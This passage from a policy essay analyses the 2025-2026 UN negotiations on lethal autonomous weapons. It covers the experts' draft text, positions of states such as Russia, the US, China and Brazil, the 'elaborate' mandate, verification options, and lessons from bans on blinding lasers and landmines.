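The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, shows what such a treaty might contain. It prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. It also recommends that these weapons be unable to change their mission significantly without a person's involvement, and that there be a way to deactivate them or make them self-destruct.

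The limit on engagements would add a safeguard that the Pentagon's directive lacks. If a swarm misidentifies 5% of its targets and makes 100 attacks, it will hit about five wrong targets. If it has to stop after five attacks and wait for new permission, the expected number before it stops is 0.25. Even if every drone makes the same mistake at once, the swarm can make at most five wrongful attacks before someone has a chance to notice.

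The draft omits the Red Cross's ban on targeting people and recommends a similar but weaker limit, restricting these weapons to "military objects". The Red Cross also wanted a narrower limit, to objects that are military by nature. A tank is always military, but a house is a lawful target only while soldiers use it, and a machine may not detect that they have left. The narrower rule would have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target.

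The Red Cross does not ask for a person to approve every attack. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records its delegate telling the experts that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon. The delegate added that the proposed measures set no maximum area or time. The disagreement with military powers is therefore narrower than campaign slogans suggest, and the draft would leave some of the hardest choices to each army.

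### The case for existing law

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The United States also considers a new treaty unnecessary. In a working paper of 4 November, it proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, which summarises a Newsweek report on the paper, gives three of the US arguments: states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes; a treaty would create one set of rules for countries that ratify it and another for those that don't; and autonomous functions,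 used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians.

The argument about updating is sound, since a treaty that named today's sensors would soon be out of date, but a treaty could avoid this by limiting effects, such as how long a weapon may search unattended. The argument about separate rules is weaker, because CCW members already have different obligations depending on which protocols they joined. The claim about civilians has not been tested for weapons that choose their own targets.

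Almost everyone agrees that existing law applies, but people disagree about whether it is specific enough. An engineer cannot tell from a rule against excessive civilian harm whether a drone may search for ten minutes or ten hours. In 1995, states decided that they needed a separate rule on blinding lasers, even though the law had long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

### Other countries' positions

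Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because some readers might take it to require continuous human control. Its delegate argued that people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it.

Britain took a similar view. Its delegate called human mechanisms of control "only one facet" of the controls that may be needed, and said the critical thing was to maintain human judgement in applying the law. This position would allow AI to choose individual targets if people had made the legal judgements beforehand.

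China has said for years that it supports a ban, but only on a very narrow category of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they start, their effects are indiscriminate, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Most analysts read the definition as requiring all five. Few armies would want a weapon that attacked indiscriminately and could not be stopped, so China would give up almost nothing under the ban. The Harpy, which China already has, attacks only radars and would probably remain legal.

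Ukraine, China and Iran were among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol in November, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which retells a Guardian report. Ukraine's position may be compatible with its use of the Hornet drone, because a protocol could ban attacks on people and still allow machines to hunt military lorries. Openness to a protocol therefore does not show which weapons a government would give up.

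Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sponsored the proposal to open negotiations. Austria's delegate warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Brazil wanted a binding protocol and said that another mandate merely to discuss the subject was unacceptable. Panama suggested that members meet for no more than five days if they only wanted to repeat the discussions of the past ten years.

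### September: the agreed text

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the Thursday, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft, according to another transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties, so he left the matter to future negotiations.

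More changes followed before the experts adopted the text on Friday. The United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The final text also lost its references to predictability and reliability. Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but did not name the delegations.

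The terms "predictability" and "reliability" had apparently been in dispute for months before they were removed in September. The December draft used neither word, contrary to the Brazilian delegate's statement that every version before September's had mentioned both. Participants in a January meeting asked for both to return, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. Ireland's delegate said that the draft of 5 June included them.

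In public, the American delegate said the main remaining task was to make sure the text stated the law accurately. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed legal terms. This objection has some merit, since the law of war concerns the effects of an attack and has no general test of whether a machine is "reliable". But the experts were listing elements for a possible new instrument and were not limited to existing law. The Pentagon's directive requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected. An international commitment to the same idea would have made that requirement harder to relax.

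The deletion matters because nobody can exercise much judgement over a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee. The agreed text still expects that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. But according to Brazil, it no longer recognises a prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.

The experts also changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" could apply to both nouns in the original order, but in the new order it clearly applies only to "judgment", so software or design limits could provide the control. Israel and Britain welcomed the change. Greece accepted it because the text elsewhere made clear that humans exercise control, but Bangladesh's delegate worried that indirect control could make human involvement merely procedural.

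Singapore raised a practical objection to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system when missiles are seconds away. This is correct for weapons like the ship's automatic gun discussed earlier, but it would not justify dropping the requirement for a drone that searches for hours. A consensus text tends to use the same wording for both.

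The agreed description of autonomous weapons is clearer than the Pentagon's in one respect. The chair, In den Bosch, recorded in a United Nations session that it depends on what a system can do. The experts had rejected proposals based on what its designers intended. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore counts as autonomous even if its maker expects an operator to approve each attack. Like the Pentagon, the chair counted a particular formation as a specific group of targets, but not a whole class.

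The agreement did not commit any state to accepting these ideas as law. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text only reflected duties each state already had. It added that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

### November: "elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The CCW's members hold a Review Conference every five years. The seventh began on 16 November 2026. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

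At the start, Russia objected to observers taking part, including the European Union and campaign groups. Members had to continue in informal meetings, and on Thursday Russia demanded changes even to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reports that Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a compromise. On the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of several non-member states.

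The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November, after hours of argument over wording. Some countries would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years.

| Proposal | Time allowed | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross and campaigners | One year | Binding |
| Conference president | Two years | Binding protocol |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding |
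| Agreed outcome | Two years | Undecided |

Under the agreed mandate, the experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". It is, but every member can veto both the text and its legal status, so a government can help write strong wording and later insist that it remain voluntary. One diplomat whose country wanted new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

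News reports differ on whether France and Germany supported binding rules. The Guardian placed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the powers that preferred a non-binding agreement, while NPR counted them among at least 50 countries calling for a timetable for binding rules. The discrepancy may be partly because France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which could put it in either group.

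### Leaving the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate in a forum where no country has a veto, as countries did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. According to Antena 3's account of a Guardian report, the CCW has produced no new weapons law in 30 years. Members did agree in 2003 on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions, but they have not restricted the use of another type of weapon since the mid-1990s.

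Singapore's delegate argued that a treaty could hardly be effective if the countries most able to build these weapons stayed out. South Africa wants negotiations but also warned against moving them to another forum. On the other side, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) attributes years of stalemate largely to states that used the consensus rule to block progress.

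The choice depends on what supporters expect from a treaty. If its purpose is to restrain the United States, Russia and China directly, those three have to take part in the negotiations. A treaty among a hundred other countries could still affect what those countries buy, which operations they join and what their companies sell, but it would do little to protect a Ukrainian town within range of Russian drones.

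Panama's delegate mentioned a less drastic option. Article 8 of the convention requires a conference on a new protocol if a majority of members ask for one. Sixty-six members would be just enough. The conference would probably still seek consensus, so it might end without a protocol.

### A declaration and one sentence about nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on commitments that are not legally binding. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. The declaration calls for legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, realistic testing, training against automation bias, and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. It does not require a person to approve attacks. Much of the declaration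 resembles Directive 3000.09, so it added little to what the Pentagon was already supposed to do.

An early version of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included a call for states to keep human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version omitted it. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provides for no inspections or penalties, and nobody has shown that it changed either country's practice.

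States found it easier to agree on nuclear launch than on drones for several reasons. A country that can retaliate after absorbing an attack gains little by letting a computer launch a few minutes sooner, while a mistaken launch could destroy both countries. Leaders have a personal interest in the rule, because an automatic launch would take the most important decision in a war away from them. The agreement also covers a single, rare decision, so nobody had to define a target group or a search area.

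Nuclear launch therefore resembles the version of the two-state game in which cheating harms the cheater, so nobody needs inspectors. This would change if a government feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders and destroy its missiles before anyone could order a launch. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system for that situation, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to carry out the launch.

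The statement also leaves a large gap, because it covers the decision to launch but not the AI that might warn of an attack or recommend a response. (The Senate's draft defence bill has a similar gap.) A president who has a few minutes to act on a false warning would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

American delegates said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, according to the Guardian. The nuclear precedent does not mean a similar promise about drones is likely, because a drone that acts without approval can win a small fight, and the side that built it can survive the drone's mistakes.

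### What an outsider could check

Other limits leave more evidence than a promise to keep a person in charge of attacks, which is hard to verify because, as Kendall argued, human approval is a switch in software.

| Rule | What outsiders could check | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Whether the weapon has a link to an operator | Software that does not wait for an answer |
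| A limit on numbers | Large drones, ships and launchers | Small drones built from civilian parts |
| A limit on range or flight time | Fuel, batteries and engines | Extra fuel or batteries fitted later |
| Only certain types of target | Recognition code in wreckage, and the pattern of strikes | Encryption or retraining |
| No attacks on people | The same evidence, plus video and witnesses | A claim that a nearby vehicle was the target |

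Physical limits are well suited to inspection. If a country secretly gives 5% of its drones oversized fuel tanks, the chance that inspectors find at least one of them in a random sample of n drones is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is 59. The same calculation is useless for software, because technicians could install a different program an hour after inspectors had examined all 59 drones and found nothing wrong.

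A limit on flight time looks promising because inspectors would not have to determine whether a drone really waits for its pilot's command. At the Harpy's top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, a weapon with fuel for 30 minutes could fly about 92 kilometres, so it could not spend hours searching. But the Hornet's targets can be over 160 kilometres away, and Ukraine is unlikely to give it up during the war. The limit would also ban long-range drones that a pilot controls throughout the flight. If negotiators exempted those, inspectors would have to check for pilot control after all.

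Wreckage can help show whether a person could have approved a weapon's choice of target, but often it can only rule that out. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, so nobody could have approved their final choice of target. An antenna would not have proved that someone could, because the software might have ignored it.

Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Militaries would keep secure records of how a person controlled each engagement. Soon after an attack, a government could deposit a digital fingerprint of the record without revealing its contents. If investigators later questioned the attack, they could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint. The two would not match if anyone had altered the record. This method would make it hard to invent an approval months later, but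 it would not show whether a person or a program had given the approval at the time, and a government could leave some attacks unrecorded.

A limit on the number of drones does not require states to trust each other's software. If a country has 500 large attack drones, it can switch at most 500 to autonomous mode overnight. The limit would therefore reduce the damage from cheating, even if nobody detected it. A limit would work much less well for small drones, which China can produce by the million.

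### Blinding lasers and landmines

Past bans have worked to varying degrees without perfect verification. In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, which both the United States and China had been developing. The protocol has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have used such weapons regularly in war.

The ban on blinding lasers was narrow. Armies could keep lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, and they gave up a weapon that few commanders thought they needed. States also agreed to the ban before anyone had used the weapon widely. The closest equivalent would be a ban on autonomous attacks against people. It would still allow missile defence and anti-tank weapons, and current software is bad at telling soldiers from civilians anyway. But the comparison is becoming weaker, since Ukrainian drones reportedly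 killed soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024. If such attacks become useful and common, armies will have much more to lose from a ban.

The landmine treaty prohibited a weapon that armies already had in large numbers. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Banner and Backbone quotes an NPR report that the United States gradually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. This suggests a treaty can influence countries outside it, although changes in American tactics may have contributed. The influence had limits, since the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

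In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, began to leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely and changed their minds when it seemed possible. Autonomous weapons are spreading during a major war, so negotiators would be asking some governments to give them up when those governments feel they need them most.

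Landmines are also easier to investigate. If a treaty member's soldiers have laid an anti-personnel mine, the mine itself is evidence of a violation. A crashed drone with a camera, a computer and an antenna could have belonged to an army whose soldiers approve every attack or to one that lets the drone attack without approval.
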